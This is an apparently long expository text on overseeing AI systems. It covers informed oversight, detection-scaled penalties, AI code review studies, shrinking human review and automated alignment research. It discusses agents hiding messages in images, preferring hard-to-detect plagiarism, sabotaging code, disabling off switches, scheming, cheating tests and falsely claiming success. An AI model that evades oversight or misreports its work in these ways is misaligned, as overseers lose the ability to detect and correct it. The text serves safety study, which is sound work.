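Arbital gives two examples with no library to search. In one, an agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that someone could complete the rest. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions, and most of the ones the overseer finds disagree with the agent's numbers. The overseer therefore can't easily tell whether those numbers belong to any solution.

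In the other example, an agent has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The overseer can't tell a picture with a message from one without, so it has to give both the same score. Training then either rewards the agent for hiding messages or fails to reward it for leaving them out.

A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is acceptable by showing the rest of the solution, so the overseer only has to ask. But an agent with an innocent picture has no short proof of innocence, because it would have to rule out every possible hidden message. If the picture does contain a message, the message and the way to read it are a short proof of guilt. Similarly, the copied source is a short proof of plagiarism, but an agent with an original essay would have to rule out every possible source.

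| Output | Short proof that it is acceptable | Short proof that it is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The rest of the solution | Usually none |
| Picture | None | The hidden message and how to read it |
| Essay | None | The copied book |

The same asymmetry appeared with round trips through a network. This asymmetry means that a guilty agent has the evidence the overseer needs and a reason to withhold it. The commenter thinks realistic cases will involve many arguments on both sides, so the problem is getting the agent to supply the arguments against its own work.

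Arbital also discusses rewarding the agent for generating its output in a provably random way, which would leave it no freedom to choose a message. According to the entry, this probably doesn't extend to very different problems. It wouldn't work for an essay, because the writer has to choose the words for a reason.

### A penalty scaled to the chance of detection

The penalty described earlier for rarely detected actions comes from *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, where Saunders applies it to the plagiarized essay. The penalty changes the agent's incentives but doesn't make the evidence easier to find. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is.

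Suppose an essay that passes as original earns the agent a reward of 1, and an agent caught copying loses *F* instead. If the overseer catches copying with probability *p*, the expected reward for a copied essay is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *F*.

This is negative when *F* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With ten of the 10,000 books read, *p* is 0.001, so the penalty has to exceed 0.999/0.001 = 999. (The earlier calculation of penalties let the agent keep its gain after getting caught, which would make the figure 1,000.)

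| Books read, out of 10,000 | Chance of catching the copying | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1 |

The scheme relies on the agent knowing whether it has copied, so the overseer doesn't have to rate the essay any better than before or find the copied book very often.

But the chance of detection can be much smaller than one in 1,000. If only someone who had read two particular books could recognize the copying, the overseer's ten books would include both about one time in 1.1 million, and the penalty would have to be about 1.1 million.

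### What the penalty does to an uncertain agent

An honest agent may not know whether its essay resembles a book it has never read. Saunders gives the example of an agent that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an original essay is likely to accidentally resemble an existing book. The agent may therefore prefer to write about the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

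Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the overseer reads ten of the 10,000 books. Each book that the essay happens to resemble then lowers the agent's expected reward by about 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. If an essay on Shakespeare is worth 2.5 and the agent expects it to resemble two books, the expected reward is about 0.5. An essay on the blog post is worth only 1, but if the agent expects it to resemble 0.1 books on average, the expected reward is about 0.9, so the agent writes about the blog post.

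Saunders also worries that the agent will prefer wrongs that are hard to detect. Suppose it is considering two ways of writing the essay, and each has a 50 percent chance of counting as plagiarism. If the essay is plagiarized, the overseer would catch it with probability 0.001 under the first method and 0.0001 under the second. With a penalty of 1,000 for being caught, the expected penalty is 0.5 for the first method and 0.05 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the second, although it is just as likely to be plagiarism.

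If the overseer knew the chance of detection for each action, it could adjust the penalty to match. The two methods would then carry penalties of 1,000 and 10,000, for an expected penalty of 0.5 each. The agent would have no reason to care about detection, only about how likely its essay is to be plagiarism, which is what the overseer wants. The overseer could also raise or lower all the penalties together to set how much extra quality should justify a given risk.

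Saunders calls this assumption unrealistic and suggests using an estimate that is certain to be too low. If the true chance is 0.001 and the overseer estimates 0.0005, it sets the penalty at twice the necessary level. The agent still has no incentive to copy, but it is more cautious than it should be. An estimate that is too high is worse. An overseer who believed the chance was 0.01 would set a penalty of about 100, which would be too small to deter copying.

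A commenter in the *Improbable Oversight* discussion observed that adjusting the penalty also creates an odd incentive. An agent that expects the overseer to mistake its honest essay for a rare kind of plagiarism could reduce the penalty by committing the most obvious plagiarism possible. Someone replied that doing nothing would be better still for the agent, and that overseers can easily notice obvious plagiarism. The same person suggested choosing some actions that clearly ought to be allowed, then punishing only actions with more evidence against them than those typically have. This would make the agent less timid, but badly chosen examples would weaken the scheme.

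### Learning from a penalty that almost never comes

An agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty not just once but often enough to get the average right. A commenter in the *Improbable Oversight* discussion gives the number of examples needed as roughly

variance of the reward / ε²,

where ε is the error that the agent's estimate may have. If the penalty for plagiarism is 2,000, the true average reward for a copied essay is about −1. But the reward is 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −2,000 in the remaining one, so its variance is about 4,000. To estimate the average to within half a point, the agent would need about 4,000/0.5² = 16,000 copied essays. If the chance of detection is below one in a billion, the commenter notes, the penalty may never appear in training at all, and the agent will turn out exactly as if it didn't exist.

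The discussion covers several ways around this. A sufficiently intelligent agent could calculate the expected penalty without receiving it, but the commenter replies that such agents acquire their goals only through training, so the penalties must appear in training somehow. The developers could also give the agent made-up examples of plagiarism with the right penalties attached, but the agent might then learn to avoid only the kinds of plagiarism in the examples. That is a serious limitation, because overseers want the scheme most for wrongs they can't imagine in advance.

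Even with a well-trained agent, the scheme does nothing to stop an individual act. It makes the agent less inclined to copy, but the overseer still misses 99.9 percent of copied essays. This is tolerable for plagiarism because someone can withdraw the essay later. In discussions with Christiano, Wei Dai remarked that copied art hardly seems a catastrophe. If the forbidden act were destroying a company's only records, no later penalty could restore them.

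Saunders does suggest a higher-stakes use, keeping an AI system from disconnecting its own off switch. The overseer would stop the system at a random moment, examine its memory and penalize it if it was planning to disconnect the switch or hiding information. For this to work, the system has to start out safe and transparent, and any move toward an unsafe or opaque state has to be detectable. If the deterrent failed even once, the system might disconnect the switch, after which the overseer could no longer count on stopping it.

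### Rejecting whatever the overseer does not understand

Dai's suggestion of giving low ratings to actions the overseer doesn't understand would avoid these calculations, but its drawbacks grow as the agent becomes more capable. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that designs a particle accelerator and justifies the design with physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and see whether it works, or they can refuse and permanently give up much of what the system could do. In the discussion with Dai, he added that some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Making the overseer more capable might not help much, because by the time it understood those actions, the agent would have found more sophisticated ones.

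Relying on the agent's track record instead has the weakness discussed earlier, since past results may only have looked good.

Refusing whatever it doesn't understand wouldn't even help the overseer with the plagiarized essay, because it understands every sentence. The argument may be unusually clear, since a good scholar wrote it. But the overseer doesn't know where the argument came from. It could refuse every essay whose origin it can't confirm, but without a record of the agent's sources it would have to refuse nearly all of them, original or not, and the overseer of the cat pictures would have to refuse every picture.

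Dai also asked whether the overseer could judge each action as if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why those decisions work. That understanding is missing when someone else does the thinking. A person who wrote the essay, for example, would know whether they had copied it, but an overseer who only imagines having written it does not.

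### Requiring an explanation with each action

The overseer could ask the agent how it produced the essay. The overseer can confirm the copying in minutes if the agent names the book it copied, but can't check a bare assurance that the essay is original. Getting the agent to name the book is difficult. Christiano noted in 2016 that training an agent to be helpful in this way conflicts with training it to get high ratings, since useful information will sometimes lower the rating.

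The overseer could reward the agent for informative explanations. Suppose the overseer gives a rating of 1 to an essay that seems original and 0 to one it knows is copied, and adds a bonus *b* when the agent reveals the essay's source.

| What the agent does | Rating | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies and says nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies and names the book | 0 | *b* | *b* |

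No bonus *b* makes the agent both honest and original. If *b* is less than 1, an agent that has copied earns more by saying nothing, and if *b* is more than 1, the agent earns more by copying an essay and admitting it than by writing an original one.

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* tries to remove this conflict by letting the overseer learn over time. The overseer rates each essay before reading its explanation, but it remembers all the earlier explanations. It gives a bonus only for information it didn't already have. The first time the agent copies in some way and explains how, it receives 1 + *b*, so it has a good reason to explain. If it copies in the same way again, the overseer recognizes the method and gives a rating of 0 and no bonus. The agent treats each essay as a separate task, so it doesn't hold back an explanation to protect its later ratings.

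The overseer rewards one copied essay of each kind, but it doesn't have to publish that essay once it has read the explanation. How many kinds there are depends on how much each explanation covers. If the agent names only a single book each time, the overseer may have to reward 10,000 copied essays before it has learned about the whole library. An explanation that describes a general habit, such as borrowing from whichever book the agent opened last, would let the overseer look for that habit in every later essay. Saunders acknowledges that the scheme doesn't help with deceptive actions that the agent can't explain in general terms.

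Training would also be harder, because the agent gets the bonus for each type of explanation only once. An agent may also learn to deceive the overseer before it learns to explain the deception well, and until then it would be misaligned without the overseer being able to tell. Saunders hopes that the agent will learn to explain its deception as oversight continues, but that isn't very reassuring if the deception could cause a catastrophe first.

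Christiano also doubts that explanations would expose the complicated patterns an agent has learned from its training data. For example, an agent that reproduces a passage it memorized in training may be unable to identify the book it came from.

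## Code review: when the harm is a bug

Unlike the overseer of the plagiarized essay, who lacked one book, a programmer who reviews an AI system's code usually has the whole program and can run it, but may not know what it is supposed to do. Permission checks such as auto mode's skip most edits to a project's own files, so catching a harmful line is the job of *code review*, in which another person or program examines a proposed change before it becomes part of the software.

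### What the reviewer has to know

Some code is wrong in any program, so a reviewer can spot it without knowing what the program is for. Examples are a write past the end of reserved memory, which may overwrite other data, and a password in the source code. To recognize an unexpected network connection, the reviewer needs only a list of the addresses the program is allowed to contact.

Other flaws depend on the program's purpose. Suppose a line of code lets any nurse open any patient's record. That may be right in an emergency department, where nurses treat whoever arrives, but a serious breach of privacy in a psychiatric clinic. By Mahran's argument, a checker that reads only the code must give the same verdict in both places, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it understands programming.

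| Flaw | Example | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | The program writes past the end of a block of memory | The rules of the programming language |
| Exposed password | The source code contains a database password | What passwords and keys look like |
| Inefficient search pattern | A text search takes hours on certain inputs | How the search tool works |
| Injection | The program runs a user's text as a command | Where outside text enters and where commands run |
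| Unexpected connection | The program sends data to an unfamiliar address | Which addresses the program may contact |
| Access outside a folder | Users can open files that should be private | Which folder users may open, and how file paths work |
| Wrong access rule | Any nurse can open any patient's record | Who should see which records |
| Wrong calculation | An invoice applies a discount twice | What the customer should pay |

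*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that the most frequent flaws in security fixes written by AI agents are inefficient search patterns, injection and file access outside the intended folder. A reviewer can recognize all three with little knowledge of the program's purpose. But counts like this may overrepresent flaws that are easy to recognize, since a reviewer can't spot a wrong access rule without knowing who should have access.

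*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of a bug that takes a little knowledge of the code's purpose to spot. A user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", so it also opens files in a separate folder called "/safedir2". A reviewer who has read one sentence of the user's request and is familiar with file paths can see the problem.

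### Deliberate flaws and honest mistakes

Suppose the hospital's software should check that a nurse works on the patient's ward before showing the patient's records, but the check is missing. The author may have forgotten it, misunderstood the hospital's policy or left it out on purpose. The code is the same in each case, and the records are equally exposed. A reviewer who wants to find sabotage in the code therefore has to look for errors.

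This removes much of the advantage of detection, which was being able to ignore ordinary mistakes, as the story filter ignored clumsy sentences. The reviewer can still ignore a misspelled label or an ugly layout. But to know which mistakes could expose patients' records, the reviewer has to understand what the code should do, and that is close to verifying that the code is correct.

Like auto mode's checker, the reviewer can act without knowing the motive. The motive matters afterwards, because sabotage is a reason to recheck everything the same author wrote instead of only correcting one line. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes is also probably too low for deliberate flaws, because a saboteur would prefer flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

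### OpenAI's 2024 study of AI critics

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on problems in code. They used reward modeling, based on people's ratings of critiques. Helping people judge code in this way is the first step of recursive reward modeling.

To test a critic on code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tried their bugs on an existing critic, aiming for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. People found these inserted bugs harder to catch than bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a previous reviewer had noticed. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

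Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the altered code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They say the contractors were typical of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, but don't claim they were the best reviewers available.

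The models also reported nonexistent bugs or trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to mention a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance when selecting a critique. They generated 28 candidates, added a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it criticized, and chose the candidate with the highest total. A larger bonus favored longer critiques.

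People who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. These teams wrote much more complete reviews than people working alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT and invented fewer problems, so the main human contribution was to remove false alarms. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced, raters preferred the teams' reviews to those of unaided people 60 percent of the time. CriticGPT alone did about as well, at 63 percent.

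Two side results bear on the difference between detection and verification. Raters agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about which critique was better overall. The question about the bug was easier only because someone had already told them what the bug was. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. For code, predicting whether there had been tampering was not an easier task that a model could do reliably without locating the error.

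In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a harder programming problem was correct, without running either. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated a great many solutions to find such hard cases but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The main experiments were also limited to short pieces of code, whereas a bug in real software can involve several files.

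### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI has since built a reviewer for real projects. It reviews every proposed change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) presents it as a defense against serious flaws that AI systems introduce "whether accidentally or intentionally".

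Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run the program. In tests, this access helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Changing a detector's threshold usually lowers one error rate and raises the other, but giving it better evidence can lower both.

The developers put few false alarms ahead of finding every bug, because programmers bypass a reviewer that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making if

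*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm does the equivalent of 20 minutes' further damage. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right. If the bug would cost 6,000 minutes, a chance of half a percent is enough.

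By the same formula, many more false alarms are worth accepting when the possible harm is severe, so OpenAI's default suits everyday bugs better than catastrophes. Users can change the balance with written instructions. For the automated checks it uses in training, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no programmer has to read the false alarms.

Authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53 percent for human-written code. These figures only roughly indicate how often the comments were right, because an author can ignore a correct comment or accept a mistaken one, particularly if Codex also writes the correction.

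The figures also don't include a miss rate. To estimate one, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems that earlier reviews had found and people had confirmed. It caught many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, which supports the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. But as they reduced the computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also couldn't include problems that nobody had noticed.

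The same model writes the code and reviews it, so it may overlook the same flaw twice, just as Zhou's judges accepted the same plausible wrong answers. OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful findings in AI-written and human-written code, and considers the results similar so far. A flaw that the model overlooks in both roles would not appear in this comparison. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

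### How much human review AI-written code receives

People are reviewing a smaller share of code as AI systems write more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured in merged *pull requests* (proposed changes that become part of the software). By April 2026, output per engineer had roughly doubled, and the company labeled about 90 percent of new pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

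| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because the total tripled while the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment throughout the period. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but each reviewer was now handling twice as many changes.

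Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-written ones were about as likely to receive a human review, got about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The fall in review therefore probably came from the amount of code. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so other companies may not have changed as much.

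Bodkin and colleagues measured review in 2,135 open-source repositories (collections of code that anyone can read) from organizations that develop AI. The table shows their results for merged changes in June 2026. They counted comments only on changes that a person had reviewed.

| Who submitted the change | Share with a human review | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no detected AI use | 79% | 1.8 |
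| Ordinary accounts, detected AI use | 71% | 1.4 |
| Accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter | 20% | 0.8 |

In early 2024, before coding agents were common, people reviewed about 78 percent of the changes from ordinary accounts and wrote one comment per 250 lines. Reviewers still open most of these changes but comment far less often, about once per 550 lines where the researchers found no AI use and once per 690 where they did. The very busy accounts receive much less review, and their share of merged changes grew from about 5 to 15 percent.

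The difference between ordinary accounts with and without detected AI use depends on how the researchers weight the repositories. When they weight each one by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes, people reviewed 78 percent of the changes from both groups. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group without detected use includes some AI-written code. The decline in comments suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it could also mean that the code has fewer problems or that an AI reviewer has already pointed them out.

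### Flat revert rates

If less review let more bad code through, programmers might have to *revert*, or undo, more changes after merging them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Programmers were also not noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. This is good evidence against a sudden increase in bugs that people notice quickly, such as crashes.

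It is weak evidence about other bugs, because nobody reverts a change until someone notices a problem. If a share *d* of changes is seriously flawed, and programmers notice and revert a share *n* of those, the revert rate is

*d* × *n*.

Suppose 2 percent of changes are flawed and programmers catch and revert half of those, so the revert rate is 1 percent. If the share of flawed changes doubles to 4 percent and programmers catch only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 percent, but unnoticed flawed changes rise from 1 to 3 percent of all changes. If the total number of changes also triples, there are nine times as many unnoticed flawed changes.

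The revert rate is informative for a bug that crashes the program, because *n* is close to 1. But *n* may be close to zero for the hospital's missing ward check, because the software works for every nurse who uses it properly. Deliberate flaws would probably also go unnoticed in normal use. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

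Tracing known bugs to the changes that introduced them is a more direct test. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) does this for public projects and finds no association between AI agents' contributions and a higher risk of defects. The method includes bugs that programmers fixed without reverting the original change, but it too can count only bugs that someone found.

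Researchers can also search merged code for flaws instead of waiting for complaints. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examines bug fixes written by AI agents and concludes that a successful merge is not enough to show that the code is good. Most of the problems it reports, such as duplication and needless complexity, would make the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but disproportionately severe. The paper also counts places where a mistake would affect security, such as code that encrypts data or uses a folder that anyone can write to. Finding these places doesn't require knowing what the program is for, so a simple tool can direct a reviewer who does know to the lines that most need checking.

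### Tests, types and proofs

A checker can sometimes find a mistake without following the author's reasoning. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls evidence of a mistake a *witness* if someone can check it by examining only a small part of the answer. A failing test is a witness against a program, and a counterexample is a witness against a mathematical claim. Someone who couldn't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow from the step before.

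Marro and colleagues tried this with eight language models, which wrote mathematics questions for one another and looked for errors in the answers. Other models judged each alleged error, and people decided when the judges disagreed. The resulting ranking of the models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people, which suggests that judging a narrow claim takes less ability than solving the problem. As they point out, this method can prove an answer wrong by confirming an error, but it can't prove an answer right.

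Software tests have the same limitation. A programmer can write a test that logs in as a nurse from one ward and tries to open the record of a patient on another. If the record opens, the software is wrong, and nobody has to read the code to find out. But a hospital with 200 nurses and 50,000 patients has 10 million possible nurse-patient pairs, and a thousand such tests would cover one in 10,000 of them.

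A *type system* covers every run of a program, though usually for simpler properties. It assigns each piece of data a kind, such as number or text, and rejects programs that mix kinds in forbidden ways. Programmers can define separate kinds for outside text and for commands, so that the system rejects any program that would use outside text directly as a command. Some languages use similar rules to prevent most memory errors. Many of the flaws in the upper half of the table therefore need no human reviewer, if the programmer uses these tools and doesn't switch them off.

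A formal proof can cover more complicated properties, such as "no nurse ever opens the record of a patient on another ward". The author, who may be an AI system, supplies the program and a proof that it has this property. A *proof checker*, a much simpler program, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The reviewer has to trust the checker and understand the property, but can ignore the proof and most of the program. A correct proof rules out both deliberate and accidental violations, so the author's motive doesn't matter for that property.

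The *specification*, the list of properties that the program must have, still has to be right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Marro and colleagues note more generally that formal methods still require people to understand how the tools behave and to check that the inputs are well specified.

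A specification is often much shorter than the program, so checking it instead of the code can save a reviewer a lot of work. A page of rules about hospital records is easier to examine than ten thousand lines of code, and doctors can read it even if they can't program. But if an AI system also writes the specification or the tests, someone has to review those as carefully as they would otherwise have reviewed the code, because a program can be proved to meet a specification that lists the wrong wards.

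## AI agents doing alignment research: when a wrong answer is the harm

Some research, like a specification, can do harm just by being wrong. *Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems do what their users intend, and how to tell whether they do. If AI agents doing this research wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, a company may release it, even though no agent took a forbidden action or meant any harm.

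### How an honest mistake could release a dangerous system

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out this argument in May. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and they consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next:

1. Developers build agents that can run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
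2. Agents and people study a more capable successor and combine their findings into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming.
3. If the result is reassuring enough, the developers release the successor and use it to help assess the agent after that.

Bowkis and colleagues examine one way the plan could fail, in which an assessment looks convincing but contains an error nobody notices. They set aside two others. Agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though in that case the developers would at least know that they had failed.

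When the harm is a wrong answer, a detector can find it only by checking whether the answer is correct. Suppose AI agents doing alignment research report a 1 percent chance that the successor is scheming. That report is useful if the successor is safe but may lead to a catastrophe if it is scheming, and the wording is the same in both cases.

The overseer has a small advantage because it only needs to catch reports that understate the successor's danger. A report that overstates the danger may delay the release, but it can't cause a dangerous system to be released. The overseer can also fall back on withholding the release. However, to recognize that a report understates the danger, the overseer still has to know how dangerous the successor is.

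In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because the decisive test is releasing the system, and the first failure could be catastrophic.

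### Crisp and fuzzy research tasks

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. The danger comes from *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

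Alignment research includes many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Instead, they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Then they have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from the results.

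Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. Each choice affects what the experiment can show, even if the code runs correctly.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can judge it. For some work, people only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can judge ideas only by thinking and arguing. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

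An experiment from July suggests that the fuzzy part is also harder for current agents to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. This is a very small sample. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work, and they were unusually well informed because they had already done the research. Nobody will have done that for a new question.

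### Why reviewers may miss an agent's errors

People make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find. One reason, familiar from reward modeling, is that agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice and keep making the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. An untrained agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, so the reviewers catch 74 of the 100. After training, the agent makes only 5 obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch about 6.5 of the 25. Roughly 19 errors now get through instead of 26, but the catch rate has fallen from 74 to 26 percent, so anyone who still relies on the old rate will overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

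Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put "scheming_test" in the name of a file that the model under test can read, which would reveal the test. A human reviewer might not think to look for this. Some of an agent's arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow, and then even a careful reviewer couldn't find a mistake in them.

The volume of research adds to the problem because reviewers have less time for each study. Agents may eventually design measures of alignment as well as try to improve them. A flaw in a measure would then affect every later study that used it.

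Current models already present failed work as successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. Such claims are easy to catch when the examiner knows the task is impossible. The figures don't measure how often reviewers would miss a false claim about a real research question. The claim that AI errors are harder to find is still a prediction.

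### Evidence that shares a flaw

Even if every study is sound, someone can combine the studies wrongly. Suppose four studies each have a 20 percent chance of making a dangerous system look safe. If they are independent, the chance that all four mislead is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percent. But if all four depend on one assumption, and that assumption has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, they all mislead together 20 percent of the time. That is 125 times as often.

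Real studies usually fall between these extremes. The third column of the table is based on a 5 percent chance that all the studies share a flaw, plus separate flaws that bring each study's total chance of being misleading to 20 percent.

| Number of studies | All mislead, if independent | All mislead, with a 5% chance of a common flaw | All mislead, if they share every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
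| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 20% |

With a common flaw, the fifth study and all later ones add almost nothing, however many agents are available to write them.

The mistake carries over into the safety assessment. Suppose developers initially think a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a safe system would pass every study. After four reassuring studies, that chance falls to about 1 in 5,600 if the studies are independent, but only to about 1 in 46 if they share every flaw. Developers who wrongly assume independence would release the system with far too much confidence.

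Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Studies can also share flaws because the agents that wrote them have the same training, or because the people who reviewed them have the same biases.

Checking studies in pairs isn't enough to find every connection. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether the two match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

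The assessors could rely on a few key studies, which would make the connections easier to trace. But if an agent chose the studies, the assessors would have to trust its choice. They could also give all AI-written research less weight. This would protect them from false confidence if they knew how much to discount it, but they might then get no more reassurance from a thousand AI-written studies than from a handful written by humans.

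### What agents achieve when a number measures success

Agents do much better on crisp tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(performance after training − the weak model's performance) / (the strong model's best possible performance − the weak model's performance).

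Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. Their best method recovered 94 percent on math tasks they hadn't seen and 47 percent on coding tasks. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production equipment, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

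A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, leaks of private information and *sycophancy*, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, the procedure was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
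2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to train a small model to behave better.
3. A monitor read the code for each method and rejected it if it broke a rule, for example by using test questions as training data.
4. Approved methods trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

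The monitor is a detector here, and the tests measure quality.

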